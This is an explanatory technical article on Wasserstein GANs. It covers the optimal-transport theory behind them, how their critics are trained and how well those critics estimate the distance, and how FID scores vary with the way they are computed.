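# The Wasserstein GAN as a baseline, and generative modelling from corrupted training images

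## What does a Wasserstein GAN try to minimise?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other so that one, the generator, learns to turn random numbers into pictures resembling those in its training set. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) introduced the Wasserstein GAN, which, unlike earlier GANs, tries to minimise the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1). W1 is the least average distance over which one would have to move the generator's output to turn it into the training data. The objective covers every training image, so noisy, misplaced or planted pictures also influence the generator.

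Diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up in many small steps, have largely replaced Wasserstein GANs for making the best-looking pictures. Wasserstein GANs are still used where speed matters or the data are unusual. The ALICE experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, runs one in production. Slow neutrons in its detector give rise to electrons that spiral in the magnetic field and account for about 10% of the charge clusters the detector reconstructs. Following the neutrons in a full simulation takes a lot of computation, so Giacalone, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ALICE Background Simulations*, trained a Wasserstein GAN to produce the electrons directly. This cut the mean time for simulating particle transport from 21.5 seconds per event to about 2.0. They also tried an ordinary GAN, which gave reasonable results but trained unstably,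 and a variational autoencoder, another type of generator, whose samples were unrealistic. The Wasserstein GAN outputs seven numbers for a single electron, or ten for an electron paired with a positron (its antiparticle), instead of an image. The researchers say the momentum distributions still need work.

Other recent uses include generating climate scenarios for insurers, in *A Wasserstein GAN-based climate scenario generator for risk management and insurance* (2026), and generating images of bacterial colonies from genomes, in *Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026). Researchers also use the model as a baseline. *Magnitude Distance* (2026), for example, compares a new generator with two forms of Wasserstein GAN because they also produce a sample in a single pass through a network.

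### Matching a distribution

A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. In generative modelling, the training pictures are treated as a sample from an unknown probability distribution over that space, and a model is trained to approximate that distribution. Sampling a point from the trained model gives a new picture.

Three collections of pictures recur in experiments on these models:

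- MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks.
- CelebA holds about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels for features such as spectacles or hair colour.

The classical way to learn a distribution is to write down a formula for its density and adjust the formula until the observed data are as probable as possible. This can fail for pictures, because almost every random setting of 784 pixels looks like static, and real digits occupy so small a part of the space that their distribution may not have a density. The usual fix is to add random noise to the model so that it covers every training example. Arjovsky and colleagues cite a study in which the best amount of noise was around 0.1 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to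 1. That much noise spoils a picture, and they observe that researchers leave it out when they display samples in papers.

A generator produces pictures without computing a density. It is a network gθ with adjustable weights θ. It takes a random input z, drawn from a fixed simple distribution such as a hundred independent Gaussian numbers, and returns a picture gθ(z). Changing θ changes the distribution of these pictures, written Pθ. We can draw samples from Pθ but cannot write it as a formula, so training needs a way to compare two distributions using only samples from each.

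### The original game

In 2014 Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave the comparison to a second network, the discriminator D, which takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to classify pictures correctly and adjusts the generator G to make D fail. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. With E for an average, x for a training picture and z for a random input, the game is:

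min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

For a fixed generator one can solve for the best discriminator. At any picture x its output is the density of real data there divided by the sum of the real and generated densities. Putting this back into the game leaves −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. To compute that divergence for distributions P and Q, form their even mixture M and take

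JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖M) is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of P's density divided by M's. JS is zero when P and Q coincide. It can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, and it reaches that ceiling whenever P and Q have no overlap.

The original GAN's objective has a weakness, which is that its value cannot rise above 0. If real and generated pictures do not overlap, a perfect discriminator classifies all of them correctly, the value is 0, and small changes to the generator leave it there. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the practical effect early in training, when the generator is poor and the discriminator confidently rejects its pictures. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight, becomes too weak to learn from. They recommended training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has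 the same fixed point and gives stronger gradients at the start.

### Moving one pile onto another

W1 comes from a problem Gaspard Monge posed in 1781, which was how to move earth from one set of places to another with the least work. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich reformulated it so that one heap could be split between several destinations. Peyré and Cuturi (2018) explain Kantorovich's version in *Computational Optimal Transport* with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds a known stock, each factory needs a known amount, and a haulier charges a known price per unit for each route. A transport plan is a table of the amounts sent along each route, where each row adds up to a warehouse's stock and each column to a factory's need.

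Mathematicians call such a plan a coupling. For probability distributions P and Q, a coupling γ is a joint distribution over pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. If the price of a route is simply its length, the cost of the cheapest plan is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W1(P, Q) = min over couplings γ of E‖x − y‖, with (x, y) drawn from γ

A small case shows the definition at work. Put two real points on a number line at 1 and 6, each with half the total weight, and two generated points at 2 and 3, also with half each. Let t be the weight that travels from 2 to 1. The rest of the table then follows, because rows and columns must each add up to one half:

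| | to 1 | to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| from 2 | t, over distance 1 | ½ − t, over distance 4 |
| from 3 | ½ − t, over distance 2 | t, over distance 3 |

Multiplying each weight by the distance it moves and adding the results gives a cost of 3 − 2t. Since t cannot exceed ½, the lowest possible cost is W1 = 2, reached by sending all the weight at 2 to 1 and all the weight at 3 to 6. This plan splits no point. Peyré and Cuturi prove that when both sides have the same number of equally weighted points, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching. When the weights are unequal, an optimal plan may have to split points.

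On a line, W1 equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, the curves that show what share of each pile lies to the left of a given position. In the example, the curves differ by ½ between 1 and 2 and again between 3 and 6, so the area is ½ + 1½ = 2. *On parameter estimation with the Wasserstein distance* (Bernton, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) uses this shortcut in its analysis.

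For pictures, ‖x − y‖ is usually the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. A handwritten 7 shifted sideways by a few pixels can therefore lie far from the original, though a person would see the same digit. Each point also adds to W1 in proportion to how far it has to move. If the real point in the example were at 60 instead of 6, W1 would rise from 2 to 29, so a single bad training image may have a large effect.

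### Two parallel lines

Arjovsky and colleagues argue against the Jensen-Shannon divergence using an example with one adjustable number, θ. The real data are spread evenly along a vertical segment of length 1 at horizontal position 0. The generator draws z uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the point (θ, z), so its output is an identical segment at horizontal position θ. Training should move θ to 0.

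W1 between the segments is |θ|. Sliding every point straight across moves all the mass a distance of |θ|, and no plan can do better, because all the mass has to cross that horizontal gap. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ other than 0, and 0 at θ = 0. (The formula displayed in the paper lacks the two halves given above, but the value log 2 requires them.) Its slope is therefore zero wherever θ is not 0, so gradient descent can't use it to move θ towards 0. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite unless the segments coincide. The slope of W1 is 1 for positive θ and −1 for negative θ, so gradient descent on W1 moves θ towards 0.

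One might suspect that the example works only because the segments never touch. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the conclusion also holds when the two sets cross in a region of zero size, which is how thin surfaces in a large space typically meet, and pictures seem to be of this kind. They prove something more general too. Take two settings of the weights, θ and θ′, and pair up the pictures that the generator makes from the same z. This pairing is a coupling, though perhaps not the cheapest, and so

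W1(Pθ, Pθ′) ≤ E‖gθ(z) − gθ′(z)‖

A slight change in the weights moves each picture slightly, so the whole distribution also moves slightly and its distance to the real data cannot jump. For ordinary feedforward networks, W1 is therefore continuous in θ and has a gradient almost everywhere. The theorem does not guarantee that following the gradient leads to the best θ, because a loss with millions of weights can have many valleys, unlike the simple V shape with one number to adjust.

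It is less clear how much this argument counts against ordinary GANs in practice. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) notes that the flat loss arises in the idealised form of the original game. Real discriminators are imperfect, and most people train the generator with the stronger alternative loss. Arjovsky and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with a convolutional generator whose pictures improved while the estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed level or rose. So a GAN can evidently learn while its divergence is near the maximum, but it certainly lacks a measure that falls as the pictures improve. Even so, *Genome-to-Image Translation* gives the small overlap between real and generated colonies early in training as one of three reasons for preferring the Wasserstein objective.

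### Scores in place of a transport plan

Finding the optimal coupling between two distributions of images directly is infeasible, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the minimum in the definition "highly intractable". They instead use Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a theorem that replaces the search over couplings with a search over scoring functions.

A function f that assigns a number to every picture is 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance between its inputs: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every x and y. On a line this means that its graph is nowhere steeper than 45 degrees. The theorem is

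W1(P, Q) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of E[f(x)] − E[f(y)], with x from P and y from Q

In words, W1 is the largest gap in average score that a 1-Lipschitz function can open up between the two distributions.

One half of the theorem, that the gap in average scores never exceeds W1, has a short proof. For any coupling γ and any 1-Lipschitz f, the gap equals the average of f(x) − f(y) over the pairs in γ, because x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. Each difference is at most ‖x − y‖, so the gap is at most the average of ‖x − y‖ over γ. W1 is the smallest such average over all couplings, so the gap cannot exceed it. We can think of f as the price of earth in different places. If prices in any two places never differ by more than the cost of carrying earth between them, a trader who buys one pile and sells it in the shape of the other cannot earn more from the price differences than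 the carriage costs.

It is harder to show that some f reaches the limit. Kantorovich's problem is a linear program, meaning that it minimises a linear cost under linear constraints. Every such problem has a dual, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual maximises over two price functions, one for collection and one for delivery, whose sum on any route is at most the length of that route. Peyré and Cuturi show that when cost equals distance, requiring the first function to be 1-Lipschitz and the second to be its negative does not change the optimal value.

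We can check this on the number line. Let f(x) be the distance from x to 2.5. The real points at 1 and 6 score 1.5 and 3.5, an average of 2.5, and the generated points at 2 and 3 both score 0.5. The gap between the averages is 2, which equals the average distance moved under the best plan, so no plan or scoring function can do better.

A Wasserstein GAN puts a second network in the role of f. Arjovsky and colleagues call it the critic, and the full objective reads:

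min over θ, max over 1-Lipschitz f: E[f(x)] − E[f(gθ(z))]

The Wasserstein GAN drops the logarithms from the original GAN objective, and its second network, the critic, outputs a score instead of a probability. The score can be any number and is higher for images that look real. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), the smaller the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, the closer the two distributions are. If the critic can change up to K times faster than the 1-Lipschitz limit allows, the largest gap becomes K times W1, which rescales the objective but doesn't change which generator is best.

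The critic also provides the gradient used to train the generator. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for the best f, the gradient of W1 with respect to θ is minus the average gradient of f(gθ(z)), wherever both exist. The generator therefore improves by changing its pictures to raise the critic's scores. In the parallel-lines example with θ positive, the best critic scores each point as minus its horizontal position. Real points score 0 and generated points score −θ, a gap of θ, and the generator raises its scores by moving its points left towards the data.

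All of this assumes the best possible f. A real critic is a network of limited size, and its training must enforce the Lipschitz condition. In *GAN and VAE from an Optimal Transport Point of View*, Genevay, Peyré and Cuturi (2017) noted that there was no empirical evidence at the time that such networks approximate Wasserstein distances accurately, and they described the critic's objective as a useful proxy.

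### The nearest member of a family

Statisticians had a name for this kind of procedure long before neural networks. Minimum distance estimation starts from a family of candidate distributions and a way of measuring distance, and it selects the candidate closest to the data. Bernton and colleagues write it as

θ̂ = the θ that minimises D(P̂, Pθ)

where P̂ is the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each of the n observed data points and none anywhere else. In a Wasserstein GAN the family consists of everything that the generator network could produce under some setting of its weights, and D is W1. Genevay and colleagues call the same thing a minimum Kantorovich estimator and treat the Wasserstein GAN as its dual form, with the critic approximating the dual function.

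This recipe does not work with every distance. A set of n training images is n isolated points, and a generator that spreads its output more widely puts some of it elsewhere, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence from such a generator is infinite whatever its weights. W1 is still finite and informative. Bernton and colleagues also prove, under fairly weak conditions, that as the amount of data grows, the estimate approaches the family member closest to the distribution the data came from, even when no member matches it exactly. If some of the training images are wrong, that distribution includes the wrong ones.

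How an outlier affects the estimate depends heavily on the family of distributions the generator can produce. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 9, and the generator can only output one fixed number. W1 is then the average distance from that number to the data, and the median, 2, minimises it. Minimising the average squared distance would instead give the mean, 4, which the 9 pulls upwards. Peyré and Cuturi note that, more generally, transport based on plain distance is usually more robust to outliers than transport based on squared distance. But a more flexible generator can reduce W1 to 0 by putting a third of its output on each of the three numbers, and it then reproduces the 9 as faithfully as the 1 and the 2.

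A perfect minimiser would reproduce the training set. Genevay and colleagues suggest that this exact solution may be a poor estimator for complicated data, and that the restricted networks and imperfect optimisation used in practice could act as useful regularisation.

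## How is a Wasserstein GAN trained, and does its critic measure the distance?

Training alternates between the two networks. The critic takes several steps towards a good estimate of W1 for the generator as it stands, and then the generator takes one step that lowers the estimate. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same procedure and settings in all their experiments:

1. Draw 64 training images at random, and make 64 images with the generator.
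2. Subtract the critic's average score for the generated images from its average score for the real ones, and adjust the critic's weights to widen this gap. The optimiser is RMSProp, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, with a learning rate of 0.00005.
3. Clip the critic's weights, so that any weight above 0.01 becomes 0.01 and any below −0.01 becomes −0.01.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the critic has had five updates.
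5. Make 64 new images and adjust the generator's weights once, in the direction that raises the critic's average score for them.
6. Go back to step 1, and continue until the generator settles.

The released code raises the number of critic updates to 100 per generator step during the first 25 generator steps and again after every 500, according to *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017), which follows that code closely.

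Since W1 keeps a usable slope where the ordinary GAN's loss goes flat, Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic as close to its optimum as possible. In their example with two bell curves on a line, a fully trained discriminator went flat and gave no useful gradient, while a fully trained critic became nearly a straight line. They also expected a well-trained critic to prevent mode collapse, a common failure in which the generator makes only a few kinds of picture. This is because, if the critic never changed, the generator would do best by producing only the highest-scoring picture. Five critic updates per generator update is a compromise between training the critic fully and limiting computing time.

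The Wasserstein GAN was trained with RMSProp because training was sometimes unstable with Adam, which also uses momentum from earlier steps. When the loss blew up, Adam's steps pointed against the current gradient.

### Three ways to limit the critic's slope

Without a constraint, the critic could widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated images indefinitely by scaling up all its scores. Clipping crudely prevents this by keeping every weight within a fixed bound, such as ±0.01, so that the score cannot change faster than some rate K. This rate depends on the network's architecture and the clipping bound. Nobody computes K, so a clipped critic estimates at best an unknown multiple of W1.

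Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) quotes them and notes that training converges slowly when the bound is too large and gradients vanish when it is too small. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) showed how narrow the workable range can be by training 12-layer networks on points arranged in a spiral. With clipping bounds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer every time. (Doubling at each layer multiplies the gradient by 4,096 over 12 layers.) Clipping also pushed the weights to the two ends of the allowed range, which produced very simple critics that missed much of the shape of the data.

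They proposed dropping the clipping and adding a **gradient penalty** to the critic's loss. The critic then minimises

E[f(x̃)] − E[f(x)] + λ E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

where x is a real image, x̃ a generated one, and ∇f(x̂) the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of x̂. The point x̂ lies at a random position on the straight line between a real and a generated image. The first two terms are the old gap with its sign reversed, and the third charges the critic whenever its slope at x̂ differs from 1. They set λ to 10 and kept five critic updates per generator step, but switched to Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and the main momentum term at zero. They also removed batch normalisation from the critic. This common technique rescales a network's internal signals using the whole batch, so that an image's score depends on the other images beside it, and a penalty on each image's own gradient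 no longer makes sense.

The target of 1 comes from a property of the best critic. If the optimal plan moves mass between two points, the best critic's scores at those points must differ by the full distance between them, or the gap in average scores would fall short of W1. Since the critic's slope can never exceed 1, it must be exactly 1 all the way along the straight line between the points.

However, the optimal plan is unknown, so the algorithm pairs real and generated images at random, and on a random line the best critic need not have slope 1. In the earlier example, with real points at 1 and 6 and generated points at 2 and 3, a critic that is flat between 2 and 3 and has slope 1 elsewhere also reaches the maximum gap of 2. The penalty still penalizes the flat stretch, because the line from 1 to 3 crosses it. A one-sided penalty, which applies only to slopes above 1, would avoid this.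 Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two over randomly chosen network designs. The two-sided version gave better images 100 times and the one-sided version 77 times, a difference that is not statistically significant.

*Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) also notes that the gradient penalty acts only at the sampled points, leaving much of the space unchecked. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev, 2022) cites a proof that the penalised objective solves a different problem from W1, called congested transport, in which the transport cost of a route rises as more mass uses it.

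**Spectral normalisation** builds the limit into the network. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix A, the spectral norm σ(A) is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide every weight matrix by its own spectral norm:

A becomes A / σ(A), where σ(A) = max over h of ‖Ah‖ / ‖h‖

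Each layer can then stretch distances by a factor of at most 1. The usual activation functions don't stretch distances either, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, even where there are no images. Computing σ(A) exactly at every update would be slow, so they estimate it by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by A and its transpose until the vector lines up with the most stretched direction. One round per update is enough, and the measured norms stayed between about 1 and 1.05. Training was much faster than with the gradient penalty, which needs an extra pass through the network, and it still worked at high learning rates where the penalty failed.

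Limiting each layer's spectral norm can restrict the critic far too much. Suppose one layer preserves the first of two coordinates and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite. Both have a spectral norm of 1, but together they shrink everything to a tenth, so the critic's slope is far below what W1 requires. Miyato and colleagues also trained their model with either the ordinary GAN loss or a hinge loss, and the hinge loss ignores images already classified by a wide enough margin. Their spectrally normalised GAN is therefore not a Wasserstein GAN, though its discriminator has the same kind of limit on its slope.

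### What "the WGAN baseline" usually means

Papers that compare a new method with "WGAN" usually mean the version with the gradient penalty, often written WGAN-GP. It is fair to call this the standard implementation of Wasserstein GANs, but the survey *Image Modeling* (2026) goes too far in calling it the standard for almost all later GAN research, given the success of spectral normalisation with other losses. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) calls the penalty the current preferred solution but describes the way of imposing the constraint as still unsatisfactory. *Wasserstein GAN-Based Precipitation Downscaling with Optimal Transport for Enhancing Perceptual Realism* (2025) also uses the penalty, to sharpen coarse rainfall maps.

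On CIFAR-10, Gulrajani and colleagues found that the gradient penalty led to faster training and better images than weight clipping, even with the same optimiser and learning rate. A clipped baseline is therefore easier to beat, which makes beating it less impressive. A reader can usually tell which method a paper used by looking for λ = 10 (the penalty) or a clipping bound of 0.01 in its settings.

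### Stability and the loss curve

Arjovsky and colleagues claimed that the method makes training more stable and that its loss shows how well training is going. They tested both claims on photographs of bedrooms. With a standard convolutional generator, the Wasserstein GAN and the ordinary GAN both produced good pictures. When they removed batch normalisation from the generator and gave every layer the same number of filters, the ordinary GAN failed to learn, but the Wasserstein GAN still produced pictures. With a plain fully connected generator, the Wasserstein GAN's pictures were worse, but the ordinary GAN's were worse still and showed mode collapse.

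In a larger test, Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random, varying depth, width, activation function and normalisation. They trained each design twice on 32-pixel photographs, once with the ordinary GAN loss and once with the gradient penalty. A run counted as a success if its Inception score, which is higher for better and more varied images, passed a threshold. At a threshold of 5, the penalty version succeeded with 189 designs and the ordinary GAN with 42. At 7, close to the 7.24 that their standard convolutional GAN scored, the counts were 109 and 6.

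This is strong evidence that the method needs less tuning, though they warn that they chose the designs to show a regime in which it works. It is weaker evidence that the Wasserstein loss gives better pictures, because with equivalent networks its picture quality was only comparable to the standard loss's. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, also cite a large comparison of GAN losses in which no loss consistently beat the others once each had good settings.

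The critic's loss tracked picture quality in some experiments but not in others. In Arjovsky and colleagues' bedroom experiments, the critic's estimate fell as the pictures improved, and in a failed run neither changed. They found this useful for debugging but warned against comparing the losses of models with different critics, since each critic has its own unknown scale. Gulrajani and colleagues saw the same pattern on bedrooms with the gradient penalty. When they trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, however, the critic overfitted and its estimates on training and held-out digits drifted apart. They concluded that the loss was then no longer a good guide to picture quality. Stanczuk and colleagues later trained a gradient-penalty model on CelebA faces and found that its loss did not fall as the faces improved. They read the loss as a sign of how well the generator is doing against its current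 critic, which would explain both results.

### Checking the critic against the true distance

For two finite sets of images one can compute W1 exactly, by solving the linear program for the best plan, and compare it with a trained critic's estimate. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, did this with sets of 512 images from each of three collections. They gave each critic 500 updates on the full sets and then read off its estimate of W1:

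| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True W1 | 12.65 | 24.78 | 43.07 |
| Weight clipping | 2.03 | 4.00 | 20.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 4.21 | 11.10 | 28.17 |
| c-transform | 12.64 | 24.77 | 43.06 |

The clipped critic's figures are unsurprising because its scale is unknown. The gradient penalty is meant to fix the scale at 1, but on CIFAR-10 the estimate from a critic trained with it is less than half the true distance. With training batches of 64, the usual size, the estimate drops to 3.59.

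The c-transform in the last row does without a Lipschitz limit. It goes back to the dual problem with separate prices for collection and delivery. A network supplies the collection price, and the delivery price is the highest that this allows for each image:

fᶜ(y) = min over x in the batch of ‖x − y‖ − f(x)

Since this is nearly exact, the fault in the other two lies in how they handle the constraint.

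The critic's estimate can be far too small even after many more than 500 updates. Stanczuk and colleagues gave a critic with the gradient penalty 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. This was a much easier task than real training, where the critic gets ten or fewer updates before the generator changes. Because the penalty enforces the slope limit only loosely, they divided the critic's estimate by the steepest slope they could find. This is the correct way to get a valid lower bound on W1, although a single steep spot can make the result too small for an otherwise reasonable critic. The result was about a tenth of the true W1 of 41.21, and changing λ, the batch size, the learning rate or the network did not fix this. In a second test the data were eight clusters of points in a plane, where a sample of 1,000 points gives W1 accurately. At the end of training, the true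 distance was still 6.9 times the estimate.

These measurements show that the loss cannot be read literally as a distance. The paper's title goes further, claiming that Wasserstein GANs work because they fail to approximate the distance. The main support for this claim is a finding by Mallasto and colleagues, which Stanczuk and colleagues reproduced with a better network. Generators trained on CelebA with the accurate c-transform produced blurry faces that looked like averages of several people, while those trained with the inaccurate gradient penalty produced realistic faces.

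Some of the blur comes from using small batches. Two batches of 64 real faces contain different people, so the distance between them is large even though both come from the same distribution. Stanczuk and colleagues found that 64 copies of the average face were closer to a typical real batch than another real batch was, and a set of cluster centres was closer still. Similarly, the generator in the earlier example, which can output only one number, settles on the median. W1 between the full distributions doesn't have this flaw, because a perfect generator brings it to zero, but estimating it for images would take an unrealistic number of samples.

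Stanczuk and colleagues also blame the pixel distance, which is large between images of the same face under different lighting. To test this, they used a smoothed version of the transport distance that needs far fewer samples, and the images were still blurry. This is some evidence for their explanation, but such heavy smoothing makes the distance quite different from W1. Nobody has been able to train a generator that truly minimises W1 between the full distributions, so it remains open whether one would do badly.

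### Right direction, wrong size

The generator's update uses only the critic's gradient at the generated images, not the value of the loss. A critic could therefore estimate W1 badly and still move the generator in the right direction. Korotin and colleagues designed a benchmark to test this.

They built pairs of distributions whose W1 distance is known. To make a pair, they chose a 1-Lipschitz function made of randomly placed cones and moved each point of a starting distribution along a line on which the function falls at the maximum rate of 1. The function's average value then falls by exactly the average distance moved. By the duality theorem, no plan can move the points a smaller average distance than this drop, so the average distance moved is W1 and the chosen function is an optimal critic, with known gradients. The pairs range from 2 to 128 dimensions, and there are also image pairs,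 which start from CIFAR-10 and CelebA pictures generated by another Wasserstein GAN.

None of the tested methods gave a reliable value for W1, but some gave gradients that pointed in roughly the right direction. Cosine similarity measures this, and is 1 when the critic's gradient points the same way as the true one and 0 when the two are unrelated. On the face images, the gradient penalty scored above 0.9, while weight clipping and spectral normalisation had positive but notably lower scores. One variant of the c-transform gave a meaningful estimate of W1 on these images, but its gradients were almost unrelated to the true ones. A critic can therefore estimate W1 well without giving a useful gradient, or the reverse, and a GAN needs the gradient.

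This is the best available defence of the idea that Wasserstein GANs do something like transport. Korotin and colleagues acknowledge that it has limits. They used artificial pairs and did not train any GANs on them. Their critics were also trained on fixed distributions, whereas in GAN training the generator changes after every five critic updates.

Another explanation is that limiting the second network's slope steadies GAN training whatever the loss is supposed to measure. Stanczuk and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN and a Wasserstein GAN on the clusters in the plane, using second networks that were 1-Lipschitz by construction, and both improved. Miyato and colleagues added the gradient penalty to the ordinary GAN loss and got slightly better CIFAR-10 images than with the Wasserstein loss, with an FID of 37.7 against 40.2 (FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, and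 lower is better). Both explanations could be true, but this one does not depend on W1.

### What the generator does minimise

Write F for the set of functions that the critic network can represent under whatever limit it has. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

d(P, Q) = max over f in F of E[f(x)] − E[f(y)], with x from P and y from Q

This is the duality formula with F in place of all 1-Lipschitz functions. If every function in F is 1-Lipschitz, d can never exceed W1, but it can be much smaller. For example, a critic that can only draw straight lines detects only differences in averages. If the real points are again at 1 and 6 and the generated points are at 3 and 4, both averages are 3.5, so d is 0 and the generator cannot reduce it further, although W1 is 2. Real critics are far more flexible, but the generator still only has to remove the differences that its critic can detect.

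*Generative bootstrap processes* (2026), a theoretical paper, replaces the 1-Lipschitz functions with a class of neural critics. It then requires separate conditions on how well that class approximates the best critic, how close training comes to the best member of the class, and how well the generator minimises the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that the theorem concerns a limit over the whole space and that the penalty does not guarantee an exact solution.

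Other recent work makes claims about the penalty that the measurements above do not support. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) states that the penalty preserves the transport meaning of the loss. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026) adopts the penalty to "strictly enforce" the limit, then calls it a soft constraint that ensures the critic approximates the Wasserstein distance.

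The gap between d and W1 matters for every attempt to make a Wasserstein GAN robust to wrong training images, since these methods alter the same loss. A proof that a new objective limits the influence of outliers on W1 assumes an optimal critic, but in a trained model an outlier's influence depends on how steeply the actual critic's score changes around it. If a share ε of the training images is wrong, about the same share of the lines on which the gradient penalty acts end at a wrong image, and the penalty pushes the critic towards a slope of 1 on those lines too. A robust objective that keeps the standard penalty may therefore behave differently than its theory predicts, and only experiments on trained models can show by how much.

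## How do its images compare with those of newer methods, and what does an FID score show?

A critic's loss is a poor measure of image quality, so researchers score generators separately, nearly always with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, published scores for Wasserstein GANs range from about 20 to 108, while the best models of 2025 and 2026 score about 2. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the Wasserstein loss, because FID also depends on the networks, the tuning and how it is computed.

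### How FID turns pictures into a number

FID compares a set of real images with a set of generated ones. Each image goes through Inception v3, a network that learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet (a collection of over a million) into 1,000 classes. One of its last layers outputs 2,048 numbers per image, called features. For each set, one computes the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated, the score is

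FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this shrinks to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on generated ones. The means contribute 1, the spreads contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, and the FID is 2.

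FID is also an optimal transport cost. Moving each point x to 1 + 2x turns the real bell curve into the generated one. Each point moves by 1 + x, and the average of (1 + x)² is 2. FID is therefore similar to W1, but it compares features instead of pixels, squares the distances and treats the features as Gaussian.

The Gaussian assumption can hide differences. A feature that is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like the standard bell curve, so the FID between them is 0. Squaring also makes the score sensitive to a few extreme images. For a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shifting its value by 1 in 10% of the generated images or by 10 in 1% of them gives a W1 of 0.1, but the FID is about 0.012 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

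### What changes a score while the model stays the same

The number of images strongly affects an FID score. Means and covariances estimated from a finite sample contain errors, which raise the score on average because the formula squares differences. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, measured this effect by scoring real training images against real test images, where an ideal measure would give 0. With samples of 10,000, the score was 1.25 on MNIST, 2.27 on CelebA and 5.19 on CIFAR-10. The scores hardly varied between repeats, so the bias is consistent. A generator tested in *Whitening and Coloring batch transform for GANs* (2018) scored 25.5 on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images and 23.0 with 10,000.

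Most recent papers compute FID from 50,000 generated images, and often compare them with the training set. Under that protocol a good generator can score 2 on CIFAR-10. The score of 5.19 for real photographs comes from a different protocol, so the generator's lower score doesn't mean its images are better than real ones.

Resizing also affects the score, because Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide and software has to enlarge CIFAR-10 images to fit. For *StudioGAN*, a software library and benchmark for GANs, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) put the same real ImageNet photographs through four resizing methods. At 128 pixels, the Inception Score ranged from 167 to 183. They did not run this test with FID, but FID relies on the same network. StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, had an FID of 6.96 on CIFAR-10 in its original version and 3.69 in theirs, and they attribute the difference to how each version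 prepares the data.

Some settings inside the generator have a similar effect. BigGAN, a large GAN that takes a class label as input, uses batch normalisation, which needs averages that can be obtained in several ways at test time. Kang and colleagues tried three of these ways with the same trained weights and got FIDs of 8.54, 10.23 and 10.86 on ImageNet.

FID also depends on which network supplies the features. Lucic and colleagues replaced Inception with VGG, another ImageNet classifier, and found that models ranked in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.9). They warned that a network trained for a different task might not agree so well. Kang and colleagues later tried one, SwAV, which learns from images without labels. On a subset of easily classified ImageNet images, BigGAN had a better (lower) score than StyleGAN2 with Inception features, at 18.64 against 22.21, but a worse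 one with SwAV features, at 4.49 against 3.43. Kang and colleagues lean towards the SwAV ranking, citing a study in which SwAV scores agreed better with human judgement.

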